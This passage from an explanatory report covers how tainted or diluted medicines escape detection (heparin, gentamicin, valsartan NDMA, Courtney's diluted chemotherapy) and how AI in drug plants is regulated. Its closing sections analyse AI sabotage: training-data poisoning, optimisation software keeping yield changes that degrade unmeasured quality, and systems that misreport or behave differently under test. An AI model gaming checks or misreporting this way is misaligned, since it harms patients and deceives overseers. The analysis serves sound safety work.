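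Around that time, CP-Pharma learned that another German company had stopped selling gentamicin and that a British one had withdrawn a batch. The companies compared notes and realised that they all bought the ingredient from the same manufacturer. More chemical tests still found no suspicious impurity, so CP-Pharma asked immunologists to check whether the drug made horses' blood cells release histamine, which causes many symptoms of allergy. The immunologists were surprised to find that the suspect batches already contained histamine.

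The histamine came from a fish-protein nutrient on which the manufacturer grew the bacteria that produce gentamicin. In 2014 the manufacturer had changed to a supplier that stored the fish badly, and histamine forms as fish decays. The manufacturer may have been sincere when it said its process had not changed, since the change was in a raw material that never appears on a medicine's label.

The first reports came about 17 months after the change of supplier, although nobody knows exactly when the first badly contaminated batch reached a horse. Finding the histamine took at least another year. The manufacturer returned to its old supplier in June 2017. Gentamicin for people contained the same ingredient, and regulators in Canada and the UK did not issue warnings about it until the second half of 2017, roughly two years after the first horses reacted. One person in the European Union had a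 fatal reaction.

As with heparin, the harm appeared within minutes and the standard tests missed the contaminant. Recalling the first batch took a few weeks at most, but later batches were contaminated too because the source was further up the supply chain.

### Missing and late reports

Some horses may have reacted during the three years without a report. Allergic reactions are a known risk of gentamicin. After the problem became public, vets began to report single horses that had reacted to good batches, including one in 2019 that contained almost no histamine. These reactions were probably ordinary side effects that vets had not previously thought worth reporting.

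Vets also tended to wait until they had seen several cases. Each of the first five reports covered between three and ten horses, and nine of the ten reports in autumn 2016 covered more than one. Some vets told the company that they wanted to be sure the gentamicin was responsible before they reported it. A fault that affects one patient per clinic may therefore produce no reports. Later publicity encouraged reporting, which made good batches look more suspicious than they were.

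Under-reporting can delay detection disproportionately. Suppose a bad batch causes 20 noticeable reactions a month across Europe, and the EudraVigilance algorithm needs at least five reports in a month to flag it. If doctors report half of the reactions, the count will reach five in about 97% of months. If they report one in 20, the average will be one report a month, and the count will reach five only about once in 23 years, long after the batch has expired.

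The reports that people do send can also arrive late. In the VigiBase study, reports took from a few weeks to over a year after the reaction to reach the database, and 35% of reports had no start date for the reaction. During the heparin crisis, the FDA asked manufacturers to send their reports early. Some were not otherwise due until later in the year, after the crisis was over.

*Suspected poor-quality medicines in Kenya* (Toroitich, Armitage and Tanna, 2024) found 2,767 reports about the quality of medicines in Kenya's national database between 2014 and 2021. About 52% described quality defects, 42% described treatment that seemed not to work, and 6% described adverse reactions. So health workers sometimes suspect the medicine when a patient fails to improve, though this suspicion is hard to confirm without a sample. They have even less reason to suspect the medicine when the harm takes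 years to appear or resembles a common disease.

News reports are another source that doesn't depend on doctors filling in forms. *The Medicine Quality Monitoring Globe* describes a system that searches the internet in five languages for reports of poor-quality medicines. Between July 2018 and December 2024 it collected 2.3 million items, of which 48,000 were relevant and 20,000 were distinct. Nearly half of the incidents involved falsified products. Journalists usually write about a bad medicine only after it has been seized, recalled or linked to a cluster of victims, so this system is more likely to alert other countries to a known problem than to be the first to detect one.

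### Sorting complaints, with and without AI

Many of these delays occur after somebody has complained, and they are worse because quality complaints are only weakly connected to reports of harm. Cenaj and Llanaj looked for a framework that linked complaints, reports of harm and recalls, and found none. They propose one that would treat a quality complaint as a possible patient-safety problem from the start.

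AI could help with the volume of reports. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies from 2022 to early 2026 in which researchers used language models to find drug reactions in text, extract the details, sort reports by urgency or write them up. *PSEBench* (2026) tests models on the sorting, using cases built from real incident reports and from Minnesota's rules on 29 kinds of medical event that must be reported.

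Judging whether a drug caused a reaction is harder. The MARCA paper describes an earlier study in which language models agreed with human experts on 45% of such judgements. Agreement rose to 72% after the researchers adjusted the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are. Current models may well do better, but if one setting can make that much difference, a company should not let a model close complaints without a person checking them. MARCA divides the judgement among several AI agents, some of which can look up reference material.

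A more modest use may be more valuable for finding a bad batch. A model could read every free-text description, pick out batch numbers missing from the proper field, and group reports that describe the same illness in different words. In the VigiBase study, several reports on a heart drug mentioned a smell of rubber, and one patient had noticed that a capsule for inhalation contained no powder. Staff can easily lose such details when they reduce a report to "drug ineffective". But a model can't recover a batch number that nobody wrote down, so someone would still have to ask for it while the patient had the packaging.

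It also matters who runs the model. Stammwitz and colleagues note that companies still receive the vast majority of spontaneous reports. If a company used one AI system to run both its production line and its complaints desk, the system could dismiss complaints about its own batches, or miss a pattern that its own measurements appeared to rule out. Doctors could still report directly to the authorities, as the Missouri hospital did in the heparin case. By then, two supply companies had already received complaints.

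## Harm that comes late or looks like ordinary illness

Some kinds of damage, unlike the sudden reactions to contaminated heparin, give doctors very little to report, so disproportionality analysis has almost no reports to count. A contaminant might cause cancer ten years later, or slightly raise the number of heart attacks among people who already have heart disease. A medicine might also be too weak.

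### Small increases in common diseases

Suppose 100,000 people take a contaminated tablet every day. If they resemble the French patients aged 40 to 80 studied in *N-nitrosodimethylamine-Contaminated Valsartan and Risk of Cancer* (Mansouri, Botton and colleagues, 2022), about 1,300 of them would develop cancer each year even without the contaminant. That number varies by chance. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, here 36, so most years would bring between 1,230 and 1,370 cases, and nobody would notice if the contaminant caused five more.

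Five extra cases of a very rare disease would be obvious. In a group that normally has one case every five years, five in one year would happen by chance about twice in a million years.

The amount of observation needed to detect an increase in a disease depends on its normal yearly rate, b, and the extra rate, e. If researchers follow N people for a year, they should see about Nb normal cases, give or take √(Nb), and Ne extra ones. For the extra cases to exceed two standard deviations, N must be at least 4b/e². With 1,300 normal cases and five extra ones per 100,000 people a year, that is about 21 million person-years (one person followed for one year). The 100,000 patients would have to take the tablets for about 200 years, or about 800 if the contaminant caused half as many cancers.

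Counting only the disease involved makes an increase easier to detect. If all five extra cases were liver cancers, of which this group would normally have about 30 a year, the increase would become detectable after about five years. But someone has to guess that liver cancer is the disease to count. A researcher who checks 20 diseases will probably find one that looks unusually common by chance. The normal rate is also only an estimate, like a control chart's baseline.

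### A carcinogen in blood-pressure tablets

Valsartan is a common treatment for high blood pressure and heart failure. Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company, made the active ingredient for many other firms. In November 2011 it approved a new manufacturing process to raise the yield and cut costs, according to the FDA's *Warning Letter Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018).

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) later worked out the chemistry with the manufacturers. According to EMA's *Assessment report* (2019), one step uses azide, a reactive chemical, to build a ring of atoms in the valsartan molecule, and the company then destroyed the leftover azide with nitrite. The solvent in that step can contain a small amine or release one as it breaks down. The amine and nitrite reacted to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a nitrosamine that causes cancer in animals and probably in people.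 The ring forms near the end of the process, so little purification followed that might have removed the NDMA.

The company did not routinely test for NDMA. The standard purity tests for valsartan mainly covered molecules closely related to the drug, such as its mirror image, as Ray, Atal and Sadasivam (2020) explain in *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan*. When the company changed its process, it did not ask whether the new chemistry required new tests.

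The company did have a clue from one of its tests, for leftover solvents, which separates the chemicals in a sample and plots each as a peak. The plots showed an unidentified peak about where NDMA would appear, and the company dismissed it as noise. The FDA found at least one such peak in the plots from 2012, when the company was validating the process. The company replied that NDMA was hard to detect and that predicting it went beyond normal industry practice. This defense has some merit, since several other manufacturers also turned out to have nitrosamines in their products. But the company did not need to predict NDMA to investigate a peak that was already on its plots.

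On 6 June 2018 a customer that had tested the valsartan for solvents complained to the company about an unknown peak, which turned out to be NDMA. EMA learned of the problem on 25 June and alerted national regulators the next day (O'Donnell (2019), *Incident Management*). The US recall followed on 13 July (Brennan (2018), *FDA Adds Context to Valsartan Recalls*).

EMA assumes that patients took contaminated tablets from July 2012, so detection took about six years. The US recall came five weeks later. No patient's illness contributed to the discovery, although the average NDMA level across 6,833 batches of the company's ingredient was 60 parts per million, about 200 times the limit that regulators then set for valsartan.

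The full extent of the problem took much longer to establish. The company concluded that only one of its processes produced NDMA, but the FDA found it in batches from another. More than two months after the first discovery, the company reported a related carcinogen, N-nitrosodiethylamine (NDEA), in batches it had made between 2011 and 2015. By then it was about three years too late to recall most of them from patients. Other manufacturers' valsartan and several similar drugs also contained nitrosamines, and US recalls were still going on in March 2020. (Ranitidine, a heartburn medicine, had the same problem.)

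O'Donnell reports that regulators also had no central database linking ingredient makers to finished medicines, and could not readily find out which batches of tablets contained which batch of ingredient. *Hypertension trials update* reports that the recall affected around 40% of valsartan patients in Germany.

### Why the cancer estimates changed

Nobody could count the cancers that the NDMA had caused, so regulators estimated them from experiments on rats. EMA's first calculation went like this:

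1. Half of the rats develop tumours at a daily dose of 0.096 mg per kilogram of body weight.
2. If the risk is proportional to the dose, a dose 50,000 times smaller carries a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000. For a person who weighs 50 kg, that is 96 billionths of a gram a day, or about 2,450 micrograms over 70 years.
3. A patient who took the highest dose of valsartan every day for six years, with 24.1 micrograms of NDMA in each day's tablets, would have swallowed about 52,800 micrograms.
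4. That is 21.5 times the amount in step 2, so the added risk is 21.5 in 100,000, or about 1 in 5,000.

The FDA's first estimate was lower than the EMA's, at one extra cancer for every 8,000 people on the highest dose. In *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products*, the FDA assumed that patients took contaminated tablets for four years. The EMA's method gives about 1 in 7,000 for the same period, so most of the difference came from how long each agency assumed patients had taken the tablets.

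EMA then raised its figure to 1 in 3,390 after adding four years of exposure to NDEA. A different analysis of the rat data lowered the estimate for NDMA alone to between 9.6 and 14 in 100,000. EMA thought this method more realistic but kept the first for setting limits because that method was cautious and internationally accepted. None of these revisions came from new information about patients.

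In August 2019 the FDA said most patients faced a lower risk than it had estimated, as Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Clarifies Impurity Risks From ARB Recalls*. FDA's *Statement on the agency’s ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue* explains that most patients received much less NDMA than the worst case, and that few would have received an affected product every time for four years. Prescription records support this. CNODES, a Canadian network that studies drug safety, found that people used the recalled products for an average of 178 days in the United States, 269 in Canada and 166 in Denmark. Taking even the highest dose for 178 days would carry about an eighth of the FDA's original risk, or roughly 1 in 66,000. The FDA still could not say how many people had taken contaminated tablets, partly because pharmacy bottles do not always show a lot number.

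Even the worst case would be nearly impossible to detect in cancer statistics. Roughly half of Europeans develop cancer at some point, so the lifetime total among 100,000 people is about 50,000, give or take 160 by chance. By EMA's first estimate, the impurities would add 22 cases. Researchers would have to follow more than 20 million patients on the highest dose for the rest of their lives to detect that increase. EMA decided against extra screening for former patients, partly because colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 4 people in 10,000, a higher rate than the harm it expected from the impurities.

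### What happened to the patients

A Danish study of 5,150 valsartan users appeared within months of the recall. According to *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food*, 302 of them developed cancer, and after adjustment the rate was 9% higher among those who had taken contaminated tablets. The margin of error ran from 15% lower to 41% higher, so the study could not rule out either a substantial increase in risk or no increase at all.

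Larger studies followed. *N-Nitrosodimethylamine-Contaminated Valsartan and the Risk of Cancer* (2021) covered 780,871 German patients and found no link with cancer overall, but 16% more liver cancer. The French study included 1.4 million people, of whom 986,126 had received contaminated valsartan at some point. It also found no increase in cancer overall, but after adjustment, liver cancer was 12% more common and melanoma was 10% more common.

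In the French figures, patients on contaminated valsartan had 33.6 liver cancers per 100,000 person-years, and those on uncontaminated valsartan had 29.9. A study of this size can just detect that difference of 3.7. By the formula above, detecting the same difference among all cancers would take about 40 times as much data, because there are so many more of them. The unadjusted rate for all cancers differed by 16 cases, but that difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for factors such as sex, other illnesses and neighbourhood poverty.

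NDMA may not be responsible for the extra liver cancers. If it were, people on higher doses of valsartan should have had a larger increase, but the increase was 14% among those on the lowest doses and absent among those on the highest. Dose is only a rough measure of NDMA exposure, though, because the NDMA in a batch ranged from almost nothing to 240 parts per million and the database did not show who got which batch. The increase also looks too large for NDMA to explain. The typical patient on contaminated tablets took about 78 mg of valsartan a day for two years. EMA's method predicts roughly two extra cancers per 100,000 such people over their whole lives, but the French difference was nearly four liver cancers per 100,000 every year. Either people are far more sensitive to NDMA than rats are, or the groups differed in some other way. Alcohol use is an obvious candidate, because the study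 could identify only drinkers whose problem appeared in hospital or prescription records.

The second explanation seems more likely, although the German study found almost the same increase, which counts against it. Half of the French patients on contaminated valsartan were followed for four years or less, and a cancer can take much longer than that to appear, so the question may stay open for a long time. Mansouri and colleagues had a national database and an official list of the contaminated products, but without the 2018 laboratory result nobody would have known which patients to compare.

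### Robert Courtney's diluted cancer drugs

Even a large loss of strength can be hard to see in one doctor's results. Suppose a cancer drug shrinks tumours in 30% of patients, and a diluted version does so in 15%. A doctor who treats 20 patients a year would see about three respond instead of six. But three or fewer would respond about one year in nine with the full-strength drug. The diluted drug would probably also cause milder side effects, which patients and doctors would welcome.

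Robert Courtney, a pharmacist in Kansas City, Missouri, prepared chemotherapy for local cancer doctors and diluted it for profit. Investigators dated the scheme to the early 1990s and estimated that it affected about 98,000 prescriptions, written by hundreds of doctors for 4,200 patients. Many of the patients were dying, but death is common in advanced cancer, and for most of a decade the deaths did not lead anyone to suspect the pharmacy.

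A salesman for the drug company Eli Lilly noticed that Courtney was supplying one practice with more of a Lilly cancer drug than the pharmacy had bought from the company, and mentioned this to the practice's staff in 2001. The doctor there, Verda Hunter, sent a sample to a laboratory, which found far less of the drug than Hunter had prescribed. Hunter went to the authorities. Federal agents tested more of Courtney's preparations with similar results, and closed the pharmacy that August. Courtney pleaded guilty in 2002 and received a 30-year sentence.

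The salesman had in effect done a quantity reconciliation, which compares how much of a substance comes in with how much goes out. A pharmacy cannot honestly dispense more of a drug than it has bought or had in stock. This check can reveal a problem without a theory about what is wrong with the product, and before any patient gets worse. It worked here because the two figures came from different businesses, and Courtney could not alter Lilly's sales records.

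A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a second wholesaler, so somebody still has to test the product. Reconciliation also works only when fraud or sabotage noticeably changes quantities. It would not have revealed the NDMA in valsartan, which averaged 0.006% of the ingredient's weight.

### Lead in applesauce

Lead poisoning in small children often has no obvious symptoms. It can lower a child's IQ by a few points, but scores normally vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, so no parent or teacher could recognise the loss in one child. US doctors therefore test many one- and two-year-olds for lead in the blood, mainly out of concern about old paint.

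In 2023 these tests showed high lead levels in several children in North Carolina. Health officials looked for the usual sources in the home, then examined the children's food. The children had all eaten WanaBana cinnamon applesauce pouches, and tests of the pouches found a great deal of lead. The FDA warned the public on 28 October, and the company recalled the product within days.

The lead came from the cinnamon, which a company in Ecuador had ground. Samples contained up to about 5,100 parts per million, roughly 2,000 times the limit that the international food standards body was considering. The FDA thinks someone probably added the lead for economic gain. CDC counted more than 500 confirmed, probable and suspected cases in the United States among people who had eaten the pouches from November 2022 onwards. The contamination may therefore have gone undetected for almost a year.

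That is a long time for so much lead in a food to go unnoticed. Without the blood tests, finding it would probably have taken much longer, because the children had no illness that would have led anyone to check applesauce. Similarly, a customer found NDMA in valsartan by chance while checking it for leftover solvent. Doctors routinely test healthy toddlers' blood for lead but not for most other poisons, so a less familiar one in the same pouches could have gone undetected for years.

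### Drugs withdrawn for their side effects

Two systematic reviews by the same Oxford researchers measured how long it took to recognise and remove harmful drugs. They concern the drugs' own side effects, and neither is about sabotage. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, even excluded three products because the reason for withdrawal was contamination. The reviews are useful here as a guide to how quickly doctors and regulators connect an illness with a medicine. These are the median intervals from the 2016 review:

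| Interval | All 462 products | Products launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The intervals varied widely around these medians. For drugs launched after 1960, the middle half of the intervals from launch to first report ranged from one to ten years.

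Drugs were often slow to be withdrawn even after reported deaths. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covers 95 drugs that regulators or companies withdrew because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% came off the market within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. This delay had not consistently shortened in 60 years.

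The time from launch to first report shortened, which the researchers credit to better monitoring, but part of the improvement may only reflect the review's cutoff date. The 2016 review covers withdrawals up to 2014, so it could include a drug launched in 2005 only if the harm was discovered and the drug was withdrawn within nine years. Slower cases from the same period are missing from the review.

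A hidden change to a product could take more or less time to discover than a side effect. Doctors watch a new drug closely, but have little reason to watch one they have prescribed safely for 20 years. A side effect also continues for as long as the drug is on sale, so evidence has time to build up, whereas a bad batch may be gone within months. But a sudden change can stand out against a familiar drug's past record, as it did with heparin. There was no such contrast with valsartan, because the illness in question was cancer and the patients were at an age when cancer is common.

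## What AI systems do in production and quality control, and what the rules allow

People ran the tests that missed the contaminant in heparin and dismissed the unexplained peak in the valsartan plots. Drug makers have begun to give this kind of work to AI systems, but it is hard to tell how much, because companies rarely publish detailed accounts of AI use in their plants. According to *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, uncertainty and a lack of AI-specific rules are slowing adoption.

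### Six jobs in a medicines plant

The table lists the main jobs an AI system could do in a plant. A deviation is any departure from a procedure or an expected result.

| Job | What the system can change | Who sees its output | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Which units the line rejects | Operators, often only as a count of rejects | Let faulty units ship |
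| Predicting quality from sensor data | The figures for strength or moisture that staff act on | Process engineers and the quality control unit | Make a weak batch look normal |
| Adjusting process settings | The product itself | Operators, if they check the log of settings | Make every later unit slightly worse |
| Reviewing batch records | Which discrepancies a person examines | The quality control unit | Leave a bad entry unread |
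| Investigating deviations | How serious an event appears | Quality staff | Close the search for a real fault |
| Sorting complaints | Which complaints staff read first | Complaints and drug-safety staff | Leave an early alarm in a queue |

Of these jobs, only adjusting settings changes the product while the plant is making it. Mistakes in the others can still make a fault that began elsewhere take longer to detect.

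ECA Academy's *New EMA Reflection Paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence* cites the search for particles in injectable medicines as an example of the growing use of machine learning. In a typical system, cameras photograph every vial and a model accepts or rejects it, so inspection isn't limited by small samples as laboratory tests are. But a model that can't recognise one kind of glass fragment will probably miss it in every vial, whereas human inspectors differ in what they overlook.

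Less public evidence exists about systems that predict quality or adjust settings. In 2023 the FDA was still asking companies how they validated AI that keeps learning, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Paper on Artificial Intelligence in the Manufacture of Medicines*. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025) records that in November 2025 European regulators discussed a decision tree for judging the risk of process models.

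The most detailed description of AI for batch records comes from a vendor, the consultancy ZS. In *Building AI agents for drug manufacturing*, Hegde and Jha describe a set of ZS agents (AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves). One agent gathers data from the plant's systems, looks for anomalies and cleans the data. Another compares the batch with its standards and writes a summary. A third alerts the right reviewers, and a fourth recommends releasing, holding or reworking the batch. A planning agent coordinates them, and people make the final decision. Hegde and Jha expect the agents to reduce recalls, but they name no plant that uses them and give no results.

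Data cleaning may be the riskiest step in this design. If the first agent discards an odd reading as an error, the later agents and the human reviewer may all work from data without it. The valsartan maker's staff dismissed the peak, but it stayed on the plots. A plant that automates this step therefore needs to keep the raw data somewhere the agents can't change them.

AI complaint sorting is also better documented in research than in actual use. European regulators are working with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre to explore language models for pharmacovigilance, according to EMA (2026). EMA expects to consult the public on draft guidance in spring 2027.

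### A deviation tool that underrated one site

The clearest account of a real deployment is *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online. A European drug company had built a tool to classify deviations. It read the description of an incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating and corrective action. The quality team approved every rating.

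During a periodic review, Bhandari and the company compared the tool's risk ratings across sites. The tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, though some should have been high. It had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it gave lower ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing.

Each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it, just as a single tablet strength of 99.5 mg looks normal until someone plots a long run of results. The 3/p rule for sampling gives a rough estimate of how long such an error can last. If one in ten deviations at the site was truly high risk, about 30 deviations would have to pass without a high rating before the absence became suspicious. At ten deviations a month, someone keeping count would need three months to notice. The company now requires a formal assessment before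 anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

### The European draft rules

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, a proposed addition to the European GMP rules. EMA's inspectors had been revising Annex 11, on computerised systems, and decided that AI needed its own annex. They wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. The FDA and the UK regulator took part as observers, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026).

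PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models that are trained on data and used in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that do not keep learning during use (static) and always give the same output for the same input (deterministic). Generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications", but companies may use it for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

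Because of these limits, test results from the spring still apply to the model in the autumn, and an investigator can rerun the model on stored data to reproduce an old decision. But a deterministic model can be consistently wrong, and rerunning it will only repeat the mistake.

Much also depends on what counts as critical. A tool that rates deviations arguably does, because too low a rating can end the search for a real fault. Its owner could argue that the tool has no direct impact because a person approves each rating.

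Before using a model in a critical application, a company would have to define its expected inputs, including rare ones, and set the passing score in advance. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out that this requires knowing how often people make mistakes at the same job, which most companies have never measured.

The strictest requirements concern the test data. The company may not test a model on data used to develop it, since a model can score well by memorising the answers. If the company sets test data aside from a larger collection, the developers must never have had access to them. Nobody may keep copies elsewhere, and the company must log who opens or changes the data. These rules mainly address error, though they would also hinder an employee who wanted to make a bad model look good. They would not stop a system that could recognise a test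 and behave differently during production.

The company must also record which features of the data led to a decision, and a person must review them. Such a review might have revealed how much the deviation tool depended on the word "sterile". The draft suggests that the company consider having a model return "undecided" when it has little confidence in its answer.

Whenever a running model or the process around it changes, the company must assess whether to test the model again. It must also watch for inputs unlike those it planned for, and have a way to detect unauthorised changes to the model. This last requirement comes closest to a rule against sabotage. It can reveal that somebody has replaced or altered the approved model, but not whether the approved model's outputs are correct.

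The company must also monitor performance regularly, and the draft gives a change in lighting as an example of a possible problem. But nobody can calculate how many bad vials an inspection model accepts without examining some of the accepted vials by another method. If one accepted vial in 1,000 is bad, about 3,000 need to be examined under the 3/p rule. The draft does not specify where this independent information should come from. If it came from the same AI system, it would be almost useless for detecting misreporting.

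Human review can partly make up for weaker testing of a model that advises a person. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, and may have to check every output. Drapeau suggests testing reviewers with planted errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. This would be better than telling people to read carefully, because it measures how many errors they catch. But it covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Drapeau also concedes that reviewers see a finished answer, often without a reliable record of how the model reached it, and that people tend to trust a machine too much.

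### Europe reconsiders generative AI

The draft drew about 1,300 comments, which the inspectors had finished reviewing by April 2026. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on technologies such as language models and wanted rules based on the risk of each use. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters would decide whether to shift the emphasis from the type of model to its effect on products and patients.

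Drapeau expects the ban to soften but gives the best reasons for caution. A company that rents a language model usually can't inspect its training data, so it can't prove that the test cases were new to the model. The model's explanation of an answer is also generated text and may not describe how it reached that answer. The model can also state something false with high confidence. The supplier may change the model without the drug company noticing, so the version in use may not be the one that was tested.

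Drapeau answers that drug companies already manage people, who also vary from day to day. They train workers for particular tasks, monitor them and hold someone accountable. By analogy, a company would approve a named person to use a particular version of a system for a defined task, and reassess that approval when the person, version or task changed. This is a sensible way to control ordinary mistakes. But two copies of one model are likely to make the same errors (a common-mode failure), so one may not catch the other's mistakes as a second employee might.

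EMA held a workshop on these issues on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with a public day followed by a closed meeting of the drafters. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to experts from industry associations. These experts know the plants well, but they represent companies that want to use the technology.

EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions EMA set for experts in advance. EMA asked how reliably guardrails (controls that block or flag bad outputs) could prevent incorrect recommendations and fabricated data, which it mentioned alongside hallucinations, a kind of error. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and whether Annex 11 already protects AI systems well enough from tampering, meaning interference with the AI system. EMA did not directly ask what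 to do about a system that misreports to pass a check.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, so its proposed restriction on generative AI may change. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final text to the European Commission.

### The FDA's position

The FDA has so far relied mostly on its existing manufacturing rules. The drug industry's international federation, IFPMA (2026), notes that the agency has made AI a priority in its advanced manufacturing programme. Its draft guidance from January 2025 also covers AI in manufacturing. Under that draft, a company would follow seven steps to assess whether a model is credible for one defined use, rather than validating the model in general.

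More guidance is coming. In January 2026 FDA announced ten principles for good AI practice that it had agreed with EMA (FDA, 2026). Its plans for the year included guidance on AI in drug manufacturing (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*). In July it added to those plans a supplement on how companies should establish confidence that AI-based software works (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

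The FDA has already sent a warning letter to one company, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which made homeopathic medicines in Livonia, Michigan. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection in which the company told investigators that it had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records. The company had also sold products without first validating the process. When the investigators pointed this out, it replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

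AI was one of several problems at Purolea. Investigators found insects and filth, and the company had released its products without testing them for microbes. It has since stopped making drugs, but some of its products were still on the market when the FDA wrote in April 2026.

The FDA told Purolea that if it resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for good manufacturing practice (GMP) work. Earlier FDA warning letters about AI had concerned whether a system was a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). Michael Davis, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, later repeated the demand for human review in remarks quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026).

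This demand addresses error and overreliance, and even for those its value depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who did not know that the law requires process validation could have read all of Purolea's documents without noticing that it was missing. At the European company, qualified people approved every deviation rating, yet the tool underrated a whole site's deviations for months. To catch an AI system misreporting, a reviewer would need evidence that the system had not produced or selected, such as the original instrument readings. The FDA's letter to Purolea does not require such evidence.

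### Real-time release

With real-time release, the tablet plant uses measurements from the production line in place of some laboratory release tests. For example, a sensor might shine near-infrared light on the tablets, and a model would estimate their strength from the reflected light. The plant first has to calibrate the model against laboratory results and satisfy regulators that its estimates can replace the test.

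The sensor can examine far more tablets than a laboratory can, without destroying them, so it is more likely to find a fault that affects only part of a batch. Staff can also correct a problem during the run instead of discarding the batch later.

But the laboratory test was also a separate measurement of the finished tablet. Suppose powder builds up on the sensor's window and the model's estimates become 1 mg too high. Software that adjusts the process to keep the estimate at 100 mg would then reduce the active ingredient until the tablets contained 99 mg. The line's data would show a steady 100 mg, and the plant would release the batch based on those data. The plant would use about 1% less active ingredient than it should, a difference that could easily pass for ordinary waste.

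A loss of 1 mg would not hurt anyone, but the same mechanism could hide a larger loss. Occasional laboratory tests to check the model would eventually reveal the gap. A CUSUM chart would detect a 1 mg shift in four weeks if the plant tested every batch, but would take about 18 months if it tested only one batch in 20.

The draft Annex 22 does not mention real-time release, but a model that decides whether tablets are strong enough to sell would clearly be critical, so the draft would require it to be static and deterministic. The model in this example could meet both requirements and still give wrong estimates, because only the sensor's window changed. Regular monitoring should catch the problem, but only if the plant compares the estimates with measurements from outside the production line.

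## Whether AI systems would sabotage a product, on purpose or by optimising the wrong thing

It is hard to know whether an AI system has ever sabotaged a factory's product, because the plant would probably record the result as an ordinary defect and drug companies publish little about the AI they use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the AI company Anthropic disclosed serious misconduct by AI models in 2026, but all of it happened during software tests. Any judgement about factories must therefore rely on evidence from other kinds of work.

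An AI system could spoil a product in three ways. A person could corrupt the system, or the system could act on aims of its own. Both would be deliberate sabotage. The system could also learn to meet the measurements used as proxies for quality while actual quality declines, which would be emergent sabotage.

### Corrupted data

Stuxnet and fast16 show that people will tamper with software that others rely on. AI gives them another target, the data that a model learns from or looks up. An October 2025 study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, included in *Updates on AISI's work*, suggested that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than people had believed. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic accepts that it cannot definitively rule out sabotage of its own training.

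*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) found that AI research agents flagged poisoned data in only 6% of 450 runs, but in 77% of runs when instructed to check where the data came from. The agents could apparently recognise the problem but seldom looked for it unless told to.

In a factory, bad data may be more likely to come from the company's own records than from the internet. Suppose Sapa had used its 19 years of test results to train a model that predicts the strength of its aluminium. Without anyone intending to corrupt it, the model would have learned from thousands of altered figures, and it might have kept predicting that weak metal would pass long after the supervisors had left.

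### How a yield target can spoil a tablet

Suppose the tablet plant lets software adjust its dryer, mixer and press. The software's score rises with yield, the share of ingredients that ends up in saleable tablets, and drops sharply when a batch fails a release test. Over a year the software tries 100 small changes, each of which raises yield slightly.

| What the change makes worse | Changes tried | Changes kept |
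|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| A property that the release tests measure | 30 | 0 |
| A property that nobody measures | 30 | 30 |

The software drops the 30 changes that cause failures and keeps the other 70. Thirty of those 70 (43%) raised yield but worsened a property that nobody measures. If that property is how well patients absorb the drug, and each of these 30 changes reduces it by 0.2%, patients absorb about 6% less, although every batch passes.

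The proportion of harmful changes would be higher in a well-run plant, where engineers have already found most of the harmless improvements. If 10 of those were left instead of 40, three quarters of the changes the software kept would be harmful.

These numbers are made up, but in any plant that searches for yield this way, release tests remove the changes whose harm they can detect and leave the rest. Chinese milk sellers started adding melamine through a similar process, except that people did the searching.

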